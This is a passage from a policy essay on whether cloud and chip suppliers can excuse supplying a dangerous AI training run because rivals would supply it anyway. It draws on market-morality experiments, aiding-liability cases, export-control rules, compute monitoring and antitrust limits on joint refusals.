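The invented suppliers A and D have indexes of 1.125 and 1.5, which fall between those of these markets. The experiment has no market with an index just above 1, where one other refusal would make a trader pivotal.

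### Knowing the norm and breaking it

Traders might have behaved worse in the unlimited market because they thought trading was acceptable there. Ziegler and colleagues therefore distinguished the *norm*, what people think others approve of, from *compliance*, whether people follow the norm. After the trading, they asked participants how acceptable it was to earn €1 by cancelling a €1.50 donation, and paid them if their answer matched the most common one in their session.

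The average answer in all three markets was close to "somewhat socially inappropriate". People judged the act a little less harshly in a market than outside one, but no less harshly where traders were replaceable. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that people still held the norm even though compliance with it had collapsed. This evidence is weakened by the question, which described an ordinary market trade rather than one that somebody else was waiting to make, so some participants may have disapproved of trading in general but thought that being replaceable made it acceptable.

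In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) studied whether people use the replacement excuse to justify selfish choices. The 2017 version of the paper reported that people didn't use the excuse when a norm marked the selfish act as immoral, but did act more selfishly when there was no such norm and someone else could take the opportunity. The published version more cautiously concludes only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse.

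Both findings could be right if a norm works partly through what people expect others to do. In the unlimited market, the norm was fairly mild and traders repeatedly saw others break it. A clearer norm might survive if people didn't keep seeing others break it. The belief experiment fits this explanation, since people changed their behaviour after seeing figures about other traders, without anyone arguing that trading was acceptable. But none of these studies varied both the clarity of the norm and the number of willing rivals, so the explanation remains untested.

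Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, tested whether merely reading the excuse changes what people choose. They asked 2,369 people in Germany to choose between cheaper products and ones with lower carbon emissions, and for a random fifth of participants, one choice had real consequences. Some people read that if they didn't take a flight, someone else might. This raised the share who chose the flight over the train by 5.5 percentage points, compared with people who read nothing. The effect on buying an ordinary cotton shirt was similar but less certain, and the excuse had no clear effect on buying apples from New Zealand.

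People who read the excuse also expected more other people to fly, but they didn't rate flying as significantly more acceptable. They did rate the shirt and the apples as more acceptable. For the shirt, though, neutral information about the shop had much of the same effect, so the excuse may have done little to change the norm. These results are preliminary, and Holzmann (2026) has since added a follow-up experiment.

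Telling people that the seat might stay empty worked better as an excuse, raising the share who chose the flight by 12.1 percentage points. A cloud operator with idle machines could use both excuses, saying that a rival would take the order and that its own chips would otherwise go unused.

### From students to company boards

A board deciding on a large contract may stand to make billions of dollars, compared with the €10 offered to a student, which makes refusing harder. But the possible harm is also vastly greater, and it is uncertain, whereas the mice were sure to die. We can't tell from these experiments which difference matters more. The participants were anonymous and couldn't make agreements, while a board has a reputation to protect and can take months to decide, consult lawyers and approach a regulator.

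The experiments may be a better guide to individuals inside a firm. A director or engineer who objects to a contract is replaceable too, and may expect the firm to go ahead without them. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for helping to hide losses at the energy company Enron. Fastow said that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused, but that this didn't excuse him. A firm could therefore supply a dangerous training run even if most of the people involved would have refused if the decision had been theirs alone.

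The experiments give a reason to doubt a supplier's promise to keep refusing a dangerous training run while its rivals sell. Many of the 83% who attempted the least profitable trades apparently disapproved of what they were doing, so a supplier's sincere disapproval of the run is not enough to make it likely to keep that promise. The number of people who use the excuse is not evidence that it is a good one.

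### What might keep suppliers refusing

The remedy with the best support is to restore people's power to change the outcome by refusing. Ziegler and colleagues suggest limiting how much each trader can sell, since people showed more restraint under individual limits. They warn that a limit on the market's total could have the opposite effect, because another trader can use any permit that one gives up. When their rivals' machines are fully booked, suppliers are in much like the position of traders with individual limits. Refusing should then be easier to sustain than when many chips are idle, even if the suppliers' values are the same.

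People may also refuse if they can make their choice depend on others. *Social Norms and Market Behavior* (Riehm, Fugger and colleagues, 2021) reports on markets with about 300 buyers and 300 sellers from the German public, in which each trade cancelled an €18 donation for vaccines. In one version, people could choose to stay out on the condition that at least a certain percentage of the others did too. A computer then looked for the highest percentage at which enough people would stay out. This arrangement resembles the pledge discussed earlier, which takes effect once enough suppliers have signed.

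Many people used the option, and they tended to ask for only a fairly small share of others to stay out, which can make refusal spread. Riehm and colleagues also found that most people refused to trade, in sharp contrast to the 83%. But their participants made only one decision and could trade only one coupon each, so they had less chance to replace others or to see restraint break down.

Punishment may also help. In another version, observers could punish a trader by paying €1 to take €3 from them, and most were willing to. Riehm and colleagues cite a 2016 laboratory study by Kirchler and others in which the prospect of punishment reduced trade. Customers or staff could similarly punish a supplier by leaving if it agreed to a dangerous training run.

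Information about other people can make refusal more or less likely. After trading in the multi-unit markets, participants underestimated how much others cared about the donations. Correcting that mistake might make a joint refusal look more realistic. But Falk and colleagues found that people overestimated their chance of being pivotal, so an accurate forecast of what others will do might lead more of them to give up. Suppliers might therefore gain more from learning that their rivals are also worried than from a prediction that those rivals will sell anyway.

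It also matters whether outsiders can tell which firm refused. *Do market forces erode moral actions?* (Baland and Ferroni, 2026), a theoretical paper, considers firms whose customers have only a general impression of how moral the whole market is. Each firm then pays the full cost of behaving well but receives only a fraction of the benefit, so the number of firms in the market affects how they behave. If the same is true of computing power, a cloud operator that refuses privately will lose the contract and gain little in return. Publishing the names of the firms that refused would let customers, staff and investors reward those firms.

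## How courts treat the defence that someone else would have supplied

Suppliers accused of helping with a crime have sometimes told judges that the crime would have happened without them. A court that rejects this defence can punish a supplier far more severely than its customers or staff could. The defence has done badly in cases about aiding a wrong, and somewhat better when judges were deciding whether to allow or stop future supplies.

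A firm can do something seriously wrong morally without being legally liable for it. Judges limit liability for reasons that have little to do with how a firm ought to behave, such as whether a legislature has given the victims a right to sue.

### What a court has to find

To hold a supplier liable for aiding, a court generally has to find that somebody else committed a wrong, that the supplier gave substantial help, and that the supplier had a guilty state of mind. Courts disagree about whether *knowledge* that the help would assist the wrong is enough, or whether the supplier must have had *purpose*, meaning that it helped in order to bring the wrong about.

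In *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, reviewed the rulings of international tribunals since the Second World War. It concluded that helpers can be liable if they knew they were assisting a crime and their help had a "substantial effect" on it. Two other American appeals courts require that the helper acted with the purpose of assisting the crime, relying partly on the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. One of them adopted that rule in a case against Talisman, the oil company that sold its stake in Sudan under pressure from campaigners.

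This disagreement matters a great deal to a firm that sells only for the money, because such a firm may have knowledge without purpose. A cloud operator may know that a training run is dangerous and still be glad if the developer cancels it after paying.

Neither version requires a court to consider whether the wrong would have happened anyway. But a court could consider this when assessing "substantial effect", by comparing what happened with what would have happened if a rival had been the supplier.

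### Two men without competitors

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, whose firm arranged sales of Zyklon B, a poison gas for killing lice and other vermin. The SS had used it to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. According to *The Zyklon B Case*, a law report of the trial, the prosecutor said that nearly two tons a month were delivered to the camp in early 1944. Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and his technician Joachim Drosihn all denied knowing about the killing.

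Tesch's lawyer argued that other firms could supply the district and that the SS had other ways of getting Zyklon B. At that stage, the lawyer was disputing whether the gas came from Tesch's firm and wasn't yet trying to excuse the sale. The prosecutor answered that the firm had a monopoly in the area. In *Statement at the trial of Bruno Tesch*, Tesch himself had sworn that it had the sole right to supply the gas east of the Elbe.

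The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told its members to be sure of three facts: that Zyklon B had killed Allied nationals, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew what it was for. He didn't ask them to consider whether the SS could have bought the gas elsewhere. They convicted Tesch and Weinbacher. Tesch's lawyer used the replacement excuse only after the conviction, when he asked for a lighter sentence and said that the SS would have achieved its aims by other means. The court sentenced both men to death. The trial report gives no reasons for the sentence, so we can't tell whether the court rejected the excuse altogether or thought it far too weak for a crime of this size.

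The court acquitted Drosihn. The judge advocate had advised that if Drosihn could neither influence nor prevent the transfer of gas to Auschwitz, he could not be guilty, however much he knew. Drosihn had no say over his own firm's sales. A company that can turn down an order does have that say, even if a competitor then accepts it. So although the advice, taken literally, might help a replaceable supplier, which can't prevent its customer from getting what it needs, it is more useful to an engineer at a cloud operator than to the operator itself.

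Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, bought thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, in the United States and Japan between 1984 and 1988 (International Crimes Database, *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*). He supplied at least 1,160 tons to Saddam Hussein's Iraq (Disarmament Insight, 2009). In 2007 the Court of Appeal in The Hague convicted him of aiding war crimes, namely gas attacks on the Kurds of northern Iraq, but acquitted him of aiding genocide (*Van Anraat v. the Netherlands*, a later decision of the European Court of Human Rights).

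The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2009 but took six months off his 17-year sentence because the case had taken so long. According to JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009), one piece of evidence that he had acted intentionally was that he was still Iraq's sole supplier of the chemical after the gas attack on Halabja had killed 5,000 people. The lack of competitors therefore helped to prove his state of mind. Similarly, if A and B publicly refused a training run because it was dangerous, C and D would find it much harder to claim that they hadn't known of the danger.

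These two convictions don't show how a court would treat a supplier with willing rivals, because Tesch had a monopoly and van Anraat ended up with one. The case of Friedrich Flick, a German industrialist, is a little closer. He was convicted after the war of giving money to a criminal organisation, and money is about the easiest input to replace. According to the Ninth Circuit, the tribunal thought it didn't matter whether the money had paid for salaries or for lethal gas.

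### A contract that other companies could have won

In 2011 followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has outlawed, sued the American network company Cisco. They alleged that Cisco had designed and helped to run the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that the Chinese authorities used to find, detain and torture them. The case never reached trial. The judges assumed the allegations were true when deciding whether the law allowed the claim.

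The Ninth Circuit found that Cisco's alleged help was substantial, partly because China did not have the skill to build such a system itself at the time. The judges compared this with the case of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, whose supplies to rebels in Sierra Leone mattered more because an international embargo was restricting other sources. On this reasoning, help has a larger effect when the customer can't easily get it elsewhere, which seems to imply a smaller effect when other suppliers are available. None of these courts came closer to accepting the replacement excuse.

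But the judges compared Cisco with China's own engineers, not with other foreign companies. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), described how the Chinese Communist Party had invited American technology companies to submit proposals and Cisco had campaigned aggressively for the work. Another bidder might well have built the system if Cisco had declined. The Ninth Circuit neither excused Cisco for this reason nor discussed the point, so the case is weak evidence of what a court would say if a defendant raised it.

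Cisco argued that its tools had lawful uses. The Ninth Circuit replied that Zyklon B also had a lawful use, as a delousing agent.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision on 23 June 2026. The claim depended on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims under international law in American courts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six of the nine justices, held that only Congress may create new rights to sue for violations of international law. Judges therefore can't create a right to sue a torturer, let alone the torturer's supplier. Eight justices also agreed that a separate statute on torture doesn't cover people who merely aid torturers.

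The Supreme Court's ruling didn't depend on whether China had other suppliers or whether Cisco had behaved well. Cisco didn't dispute there that international law recognises liability for aiding. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026) concludes that the ruling has largely closed American federal courts to suits of this kind. The ruling doesn't bind prosecutors in other countries, such as those who charged van Anraat.

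### Services open to everybody

After an Islamic State gunman attacked the Reina nightclub in Istanbul in 2017, relatives of one of the dead sued Facebook, Google and Twitter. They said the companies had knowingly let the group recruit and raise money on their platforms. An American statute lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who aids an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023).

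The justices took their framework from a 1983 case about Linda Hamilton, who lived with a burglar, kept his accounts and handled payments for the goods he stole. He killed a man during a break-in, and an appeals court held her liable too, although she wasn't there and may have known nothing about it. The court considered what kind of act she had assisted, how much she helped and for how long, whether she was present, her relationship with the burglar, and her state of mind. Judges also weigh help and knowledge together, so a defendant who gave less help must have had a guiltier state of mind to be held liable.

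Nothing on that list concerns whether someone else would have given the same help. Plenty of people could have done Hamilton's bookkeeping, but the court in her case stressed that turning stolen goods into usable money is crucial to any thief, a point about the task rather than the person doing it. The judges in the Cisco case reasoned the same way when they relied on Chinese officials' descriptions of the technology as "essential". A cloud operator could hardly deny that computing power is essential to a training run, however many competitors it has.

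The social-media companies won for a different reason. Islamic State had used their platforms on the same terms as billions of other people, without special treatment, and the U.S. Supreme Court worried that a broad rule would make "ordinary merchants" liable for any misuse of their goods. In its view, the lower court had wrongly focused on how valuable the platforms were to Islamic State instead of asking whether the companies had culpably associated themselves with the attack.

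So *Taamneh* protects firms that deal with everybody alike, whether or not they have rivals. A cloud operator that negotiates a contract with one developer and sets aside a building for it is often as replaceable as those firms, but it is much less like Twitter. The justices also warned that the outcome could differ for firms that provide a routine service in an unusual way or sell unusually dangerous products, as Frost Brown Todd's *Supreme Court Defines Limits of Social Media Company Liability* points out. *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies* notes that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson called the decision "narrow in important respects".

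### Coal mines and proof of substitution

Courts have examined this defence most closely in disputes over fossil fuels, where lawyers call it *market substitution*. In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), a company wanted to mine 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years at Rocky Hill in New South Wales. It argued that if the court refused permission, steelmakers would burn coal from elsewhere, so refusal would not benefit the climate.

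Brian Preston, the chief judge of the state's Land and Environment Court, found that the company hadn't shown that new mines abroad would open to fill the gap, and he thought it far from certain that other countries would approve them. He added that an unacceptable impact doesn't become acceptable because a hypothetical alternative might have the same one. He refused permission partly because of the mine's effects on the landscape and the local community, so the case didn't depend on the climate argument alone.

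A company might be able to show that rivals would replace some of its supply, but not enough of it. Rocky Hill's coal would have caused at least 38 million tonnes of greenhouse-gas emissions. If rivals replaced three quarters of the coal, as the elasticities assumed earlier for computing power imply, refusing the mine would still prevent about 9.5 million tonnes. An American appeals court made a similar point in 2017 about coal leases in Wyoming. The Bureau of Land Management had assumed that other mines would replace every ton. The judges found this irrational, because removing so much coal from the market would raise its price and lead power companies to burn less.

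Other courts have accepted the argument. In 2016 Queensland's Court of Appeal let stand a finding that stopping one large mine would not reduce global emissions, because power stations would buy their coal elsewhere. In 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague overturned an order that would have made Shell cut emissions, including those of its customers, by 45%. The judges agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but they refused to make an order that would achieve nothing. Shell could have met the target by ceasing to resell other companies' fuel, and competitors would have taken over that trade. The environmental group that brought the case appealed.

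The Shell case suggests why the excuse works better here than it did for Tesch. A court punishing someone for aiding a crime judges what that person did, while a court deciding whether to forbid a sale naturally considers what forbidding it would accomplish. Much then depends on who has the burden of proof. Gloucester Resources needed permission, so the lack of evidence that others would fill the gap counted against it. A cloud operator usually needs no permission to rent out machines (export licences are an exception), so anyone asking a court to stop it would probably have to show that its rivals would not fill the gap.

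### What the UN asks of a firm without leverage

Many companies have promised to follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011 but which are not law. The Principles distinguish three ways a firm can be involved in harm. A firm *causes* harm if its own activities produce it. It *contributes* if it helps or encourages someone else to do the harm, as when an internet company hands over user data that a government uses to track down dissidents. Its products are *directly linked* to harm if a business partner does the harm without any contribution from the firm, as when a clothing brand's supplier secretly passes work on to children.

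A firm that contributes to harm should stop contributing, and use any *leverage* it has (the ability to change what the other party does) to reduce the harm that remains. A firm that is only linked to the harm should use its leverage, and if it has too little, try to get more, for example by working with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account any harm that leaving would do. A firm that stays should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and accept the consequences for its reputation and finances.

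A replaceable supplier usually has little leverage, because its customer can ignore a threat to leave. Suppliers who use the replacement excuse take this as a reason to keep selling. Under the Guiding Principles, it is a reason to join forces with other suppliers and, if that doesn't work, to seriously consider leaving. The Principles also instruct firms to weigh the harm of leaving, so a firm that honestly expects a more careless rival to take its place has some grounds for staying.

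The line between contributing to a harm and being linked to it is blurred. The OECD, whose guidelines for multinational companies use the same categories, says a contribution must be substantial, not minor or trivial. John Ruggie, who drafted the Guiding Principles, thought a firm could move from one category to the other, depending on how far it enabled the harm, what it knew and what it did about it. A cloud operator that was at first only linked to a harm could therefore become a contributor if it learned of the danger and did nothing.

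### A cloud firm whose customer warns it

Suppose D has agreed to provide 100 of the 400 megawatts that a training run needs. Before the run starts, the developer tells D in writing that its own evaluators estimate a 1% chance of catastrophe and that it has decided to skip the safety work they recommended.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that AI supply chains tend to separate knowledge of a risk from control over it. They propose that regulators allocate responsibility according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. (Microsoft, a large cloud operator, funded the work.) They focus mainly on AI systems already in use, but their criteria fit D quite well. The warning gives D knowledge that cloud firms usually lack, and D has always controlled its own machines.

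A court applying the law on aiding would probably find that D's help was substantial. D provides a quarter of the computing power for months under a contract negotiated with one customer, and its staff keep the machines running. This is closer to Hamilton's bookkeeping than to Twitter's open platform, although a judge might still see supplying standard machines at a standard price as ordinary commerce.

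D's state of mind is harder to judge. The court in Hamburg convicted Tesch of supplying gas that he knew would be used to kill people, whereas D knows only of a small chance of disaster. Dutch criminal law treats someone who knowingly accepts a "considerable chance" of a result as intending it, but few lawyers would call a 1% chance considerable. A court that requires purpose would almost certainly not convict D.

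The larger obstacle is that there may be no wrong for D to aid. *Taamneh* restates the ordinary rule that a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages, requires an injury and not just a plan. If the evaluators are right, there is a 99% chance that the run injures nobody, in which case nobody can sue D for damages. Nearly all the aiding cases concern people who had already been killed or tortured, while the duty to refuse has to apply before training starts, when there is only a risk. The Guiding Principles cover potential harm, but no court enforces them directly. Someone who feared the run could ask a judge to forbid D from supplying it, but D would then answer, much as Shell could, that an order against one supplier would achieve nothing.

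If the catastrophe happened, the victims might instead claim that D had been negligent. They would normally have to show that they would have escaped harm if D had taken proper care. D would reply that A, B and C had enough power to carry out the run without D. This defence would have a better chance here than in a claim for aiding, but D couldn't count on winning, because judges sometimes relax the test when several causes were each sufficient to produce the harm.

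Even a court that rejected all of D's defences couldn't make it pay for all the damage. The run's expected harm in the earlier example is $3 billion, but suppose D is worth only $10 billion. D can't lose more than that, so with a 1% risk of catastrophe its expected liability is at most $100 million. If it has a one in five chance of losing the case, that maximum falls to $20 million, which is less than the $50 million it would earn from the contract. A firm that cared only about its legal exposure would therefore supply the run, even if it were pivotal.

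## Rules that require refusal and rules that hinder it

Under export-control law, the government can punish a supplier for an unlicensed sale before anyone is hurt, and it doesn't have to show that the sale changed anything. This law is the nearest thing in the United States to a legal duty to refuse dangerous training, although it applies only to some customers and some dangers. Competition law hinders joint refusal, because suppliers that agree to turn a customer away may be breaking it.

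### Training models for weapons programmes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive technology. In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS (2025) warned that suppliers may need a licence to help train an AI model if they know it will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning covers training for organisations based in Macau or in countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, Russia and Iran.

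The warning covers a chip company that sells processors to a foreign cloud operator for this purpose, and an operator that uses processors it already has for the same purpose. It also covers any American person or company that provides "support" or does a job that may assist the training. An engineer who keeps the machines running could therefore need a licence without shipping anything.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability. Firms also may not "self-blind", or avoid the facts in order to claim ignorance. But the rule depends on whether the supplier knows the model's purpose, not on how likely harm is. If D is 90% sure that a customer trains models for a foreign nuclear weapons programme, it has knowledge, even if it expects that nobody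 will ever use the weapons. If an American developer tells D that its run has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the rule doesn't apply, because the customer is American and doesn't intend the harm. The rule therefore excludes almost all cases of loss of control.

The statement has no exception for a supplier whose customer could go elsewhere, and the penalties can be large. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending $126 million of chip-making machines to a blacklisted company in China without a licence. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), that was twice the value of the goods and the most the statute allows. Suppose D's contract is worth $200 million, of which it would keep $50 million. The largest penalty would then be $400 million, so a 12.5% chance of paying it would cancel out the $50 million. In the earlier example,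 D's expected liability for a catastrophe was at most $20 million.

The statement is guidance, not a regulation. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) points out that the statement can still give exporters the "knowledge" that triggers a licence requirement. BIS didn't mention the statement when it announced a broader rule in November 2026. But Jones Day notes that use-based restrictions remain, so a supplier that knowingly helped a weapons programme would probably gain little even if BIS withdrew the statement.

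### Checking who rents the machines

If a supplier's duty to refuse depends on what it knows, it has a reason to ask customers few questions. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies identify their customers much as banks do and report very large training runs. In 2024 Heim and other colleagues added that cloud companies could keep records, verify what customers were doing and cut off those who broke the rules.

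The Biden administration took up part of this idea in January 2024, when it proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. According to Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, the reports would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses. President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal in January 2025, and Lu still called the rule a draft later that year.

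The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives chip sellers, as well as data centres, a duty to check. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives companies based in Macau or the embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 Nvidia H100 chips are enough to cross this threshold. A run on a million H100s, the size assumed earlier, would use more than a thousand times as many.

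| Who rents 1,000 H100s, and where | Does the November 2026 data-centre rule apply? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company, in Malaysia | Yes |
| A Singaporean company training a model for a Chinese one, in Malaysia | Yes |
| A Chinese company, in Texas | No |
| An American developer, in Texas | No |

The second row is a "yes" because the rule also covers customers who train models on a listed company's behalf, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The third is a "no" because chips in an American data centre have never left the country.

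Exporters must now find out whom a data centre serves and who owns those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes the exporter knew about the forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before selling. The duty also continues after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if the operator starts using them for a listed customer, and that data centres with such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

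The rule may not survive a challenge in court. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export (Legal 500, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS the power to regulate remote access (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of its rule.

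### What a cloud operator can see

A customer's name and owners are on paper somewhere. Whether its model is dangerous is much harder for a cloud operator to find out.

An operator can measure how many chips a customer uses, how long they run and how much electricity they use. When thousands of closely linked chips run steadily for weeks, the customer is usually training a model. The operator can also estimate the size of the run. Suppose D provides its 100 megawatts for 90 days, and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That powers about 71,000 chips, which perform roughly 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations over the 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds).

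But D sees only its own part of the run. If the developer rents 100 megawatts from each of the four suppliers, the run uses about 8.9 × 10²⁶ operations. If a rule made each supplier report anything above 5 × 10²⁶ on its own machines, none of them would report the run. The November rule deals with this problem for its own threshold by adding together data centres that work as one system. A domestic rule would need something similar, and somebody would have to collect the figures from competing firms.

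Size also doesn't show what a model can do. Two runs of the same size could produce a dangerous model and a harmless one, and the operator usually can't look inside to tell them apart. Lu describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys, and also offer *confidential computing*, which prevents the operator from seeing the data even while the chips are processing it. Lu mainly criticized the 2024 proposal for asking cloud companies to flag models by their capabilities without settling who would determine those capabilities or how.

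American constitutional law may limit what the government can do. Lu thinks the government can probably require companies to report plain facts such as computing power and duration. Forcing them to build a way into encrypted data would probably be compelled speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and searching a customer's encrypted files might violate the Fourth.

The contract clause described earlier can give a supplier some of what it needs by letting it suspend service if an outside evaluator finds serious danger. The evaluators that Amodei proposes would examine the training process as well as finished models, so D could learn far more from them than from its own meters, without reading the developer's data. A developer in a hurry might refuse the clause and go to C, so the clause works best if several suppliers ask for it or a regulator requires it.

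### Whether Huawei would fill the gap

American export regulations address replaceable suppliers under the term *foreign availability*. The Commerce Department can find a control ineffective if a foreign product is of comparable quality, the country concerned can get it, and there is enough of it to defeat the control's purpose. Even then, the president can keep the control for national security reasons while negotiating with the governments whose companies supply the product.

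An exporter may ask the government to review a rule because rivals are selling, but it has to obey the rule in the meantime. Foreign availability is a reason to change the law for all exporters, but it is not a defence for breaking it. BIS sometimes adjusts its controls for this reason. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reported that BIS had begun to presume approval for some advanced chips that faced foreign competition.

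When he ran Nvidia, Jensen Huang argued that Huawei would supply AI chips to China if American companies couldn't sell them there. Nvidia had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but we can test it against the three conditions.

Huawei's chips are clearly available, at least inside China, but Chinese customers' behaviour after the controls tightened suggests that the chips fell short in quality, quantity or both. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, as data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia's B300 chips also turned up recently in a data centre that China Telecom used. Chinese companies would have had little reason to go to this trouble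 if they could get enough equally good chips at home. Some may have preferred Nvidia's software, but in that case Huawei's product still wasn't a full replacement.

The claim looks stronger over a longer period. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that Chinese customers want 100 units of computing power a year and Huawei can make 40. The index for Nvidia's rivals is then 0.4, so Nvidia is pivotal, and its refusal leaves customers 60 units short. If Huawei can make 100 units two years later, the refusal causes a shortage that shrinks as Huawei grows and ends after two years. Now suppose that Huawei would have stayed at 40 units if Nvidia's refusal hadn't left it all those customers. In that case, the refusal helped to create Nvidia's replacement. A government planning for the next decade has to take this effect into account, though a supplier worried about a training run next spring can largely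 ignore it.

The American government adopted a compromise in January 2026. BIS stopped presuming that it would deny licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip in China and began deciding case by case. Applicants must show that the sale won't reduce the supply available to American customers and that the buyer screens its own customers. BIS still presumes that it will deny licences for better chips, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains.

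Unlike an individual supplier, a government can also make rivals less willing to step in when a supplier refuses. On the same day as its statement on training, BIS warned that Huawei had its Ascend chips made in violation of American export controls, so anyone who bought or used them might face penalties. A cloud operator in China may ignore this warning, but one that also needs Nvidia chips has good reason not to. BIS can also blacklist foreign firms that train models for the weapons programmes it is worried about, even if they have broken none of its rules.

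### Promising not to undercut a refusal

Countries that export nuclear technology faced a similar problem, because a buyer that one government turned away could try another. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member governments include the United States, Russia and China, deals with this through an understanding about goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses. A government that refuses an export on non-proliferation grounds notifies the others, who are then expected to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. The understanding isn't legally binding, and it doesn't give the first government a veto.

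A *no-undercut rule* of this kind can make a redundant supplier pivotal. Suppose the developer buys 100 megawatts from each of A, B, C and D, and A still has 150 megawatts to spare, B has 100 and C has 50. If D refuses, either A or B could fill the gap alone, so D is redundant, with an index of 1.5. Under a no-undercut rule, A, B and C may go on supplying their combined 300 megawatts but may not replace D's 100. Only those 300 megawatts now count towards D's index, which falls to 0.75, so D's refusal stops the run. A, B and C would each have the same index under the rule, so a refusal by any one of them would also stop the run.

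The rule also doesn't have to work perfectly. If A and B each independently have a 90% chance of respecting D's refusal, the refusal stops the run 81% of the time. Without the rule, it would almost never stop it.

Under this arrangement, one mistaken or self-interested supplier could block a harmless run. This is less of a problem for nuclear exporters, because governments make the refusals and mostly don't compete with the buyer. In a version for cloud operators, an outsider would need to check the reason for each refusal, and each refusal would need an expiry date. The arrangement would also need government backing, because the same promise made only between companies could be illegal.

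### When refusing together breaks the law

Any one of the four suppliers may turn the developer away, since American law generally lets a company choose its customers. A and B may also both refuse after reading the same warning, if each decides separately. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint refusal to deal can be an illegal boycott.

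In 1983 about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people at public expense, agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in within about two weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal and that there was no need to examine its actual effects. The Court was willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that the higher ones gave defendants better lawyers, but held that a good cause was no defence.

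These lawyers withheld their service to get more money, whereas suppliers that turned down a dangerous run would give up money. The Court distinguished the lawyers from Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, whose boycott of white merchants it had protected in 1982. The residents wanted equal rights and had no business interest in the boycott. A cloud operator that refuses out of fear of a catastrophe resembles the residents in its motive, but it competes in the market it is restricting.

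The suppliers might even profit from refusing together. In the earlier example of a market with 2,000 megawatts, withdrawing 100 raised the price by 2.5% if buyers and rivals could adjust fairly easily. Suppose the four suppliers, with 700 megawatts between them, jointly withhold 100. Their remaining 600 then earn as much as 615 did before, so they lose money. But if buyers and rivals can barely adjust, the price rises by 25%. The remaining 600 then earn as much as 750 did before, so the suppliers profit. Competition authorities can't tell from the refusal alone whether the firms fear the training run or are acting as a cartel to raise prices.

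An appeal to safety may not help either. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court replied that the Sherman Act doesn't let an industry defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Suppliers could answer that they object only to one training run, not to competition in general. That difference seems real, but no court has yet had to decide whether it is enough.

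These rules create a problem for the pledge described earlier, which takes effect once enough suppliers have signed. Because each firm's promise depends on the others' promises, the pledge is clearly an agreement between competitors to restrict supply. Adding a deposit that a firm forfeits if it breaks the pledge would make the arrangement look even more like a cartel. The pledge is the arrangement most likely to work, but it also carries the greatest legal risk, and fear of a lawsuit can make a joint refusal infeasible even for willing firms.

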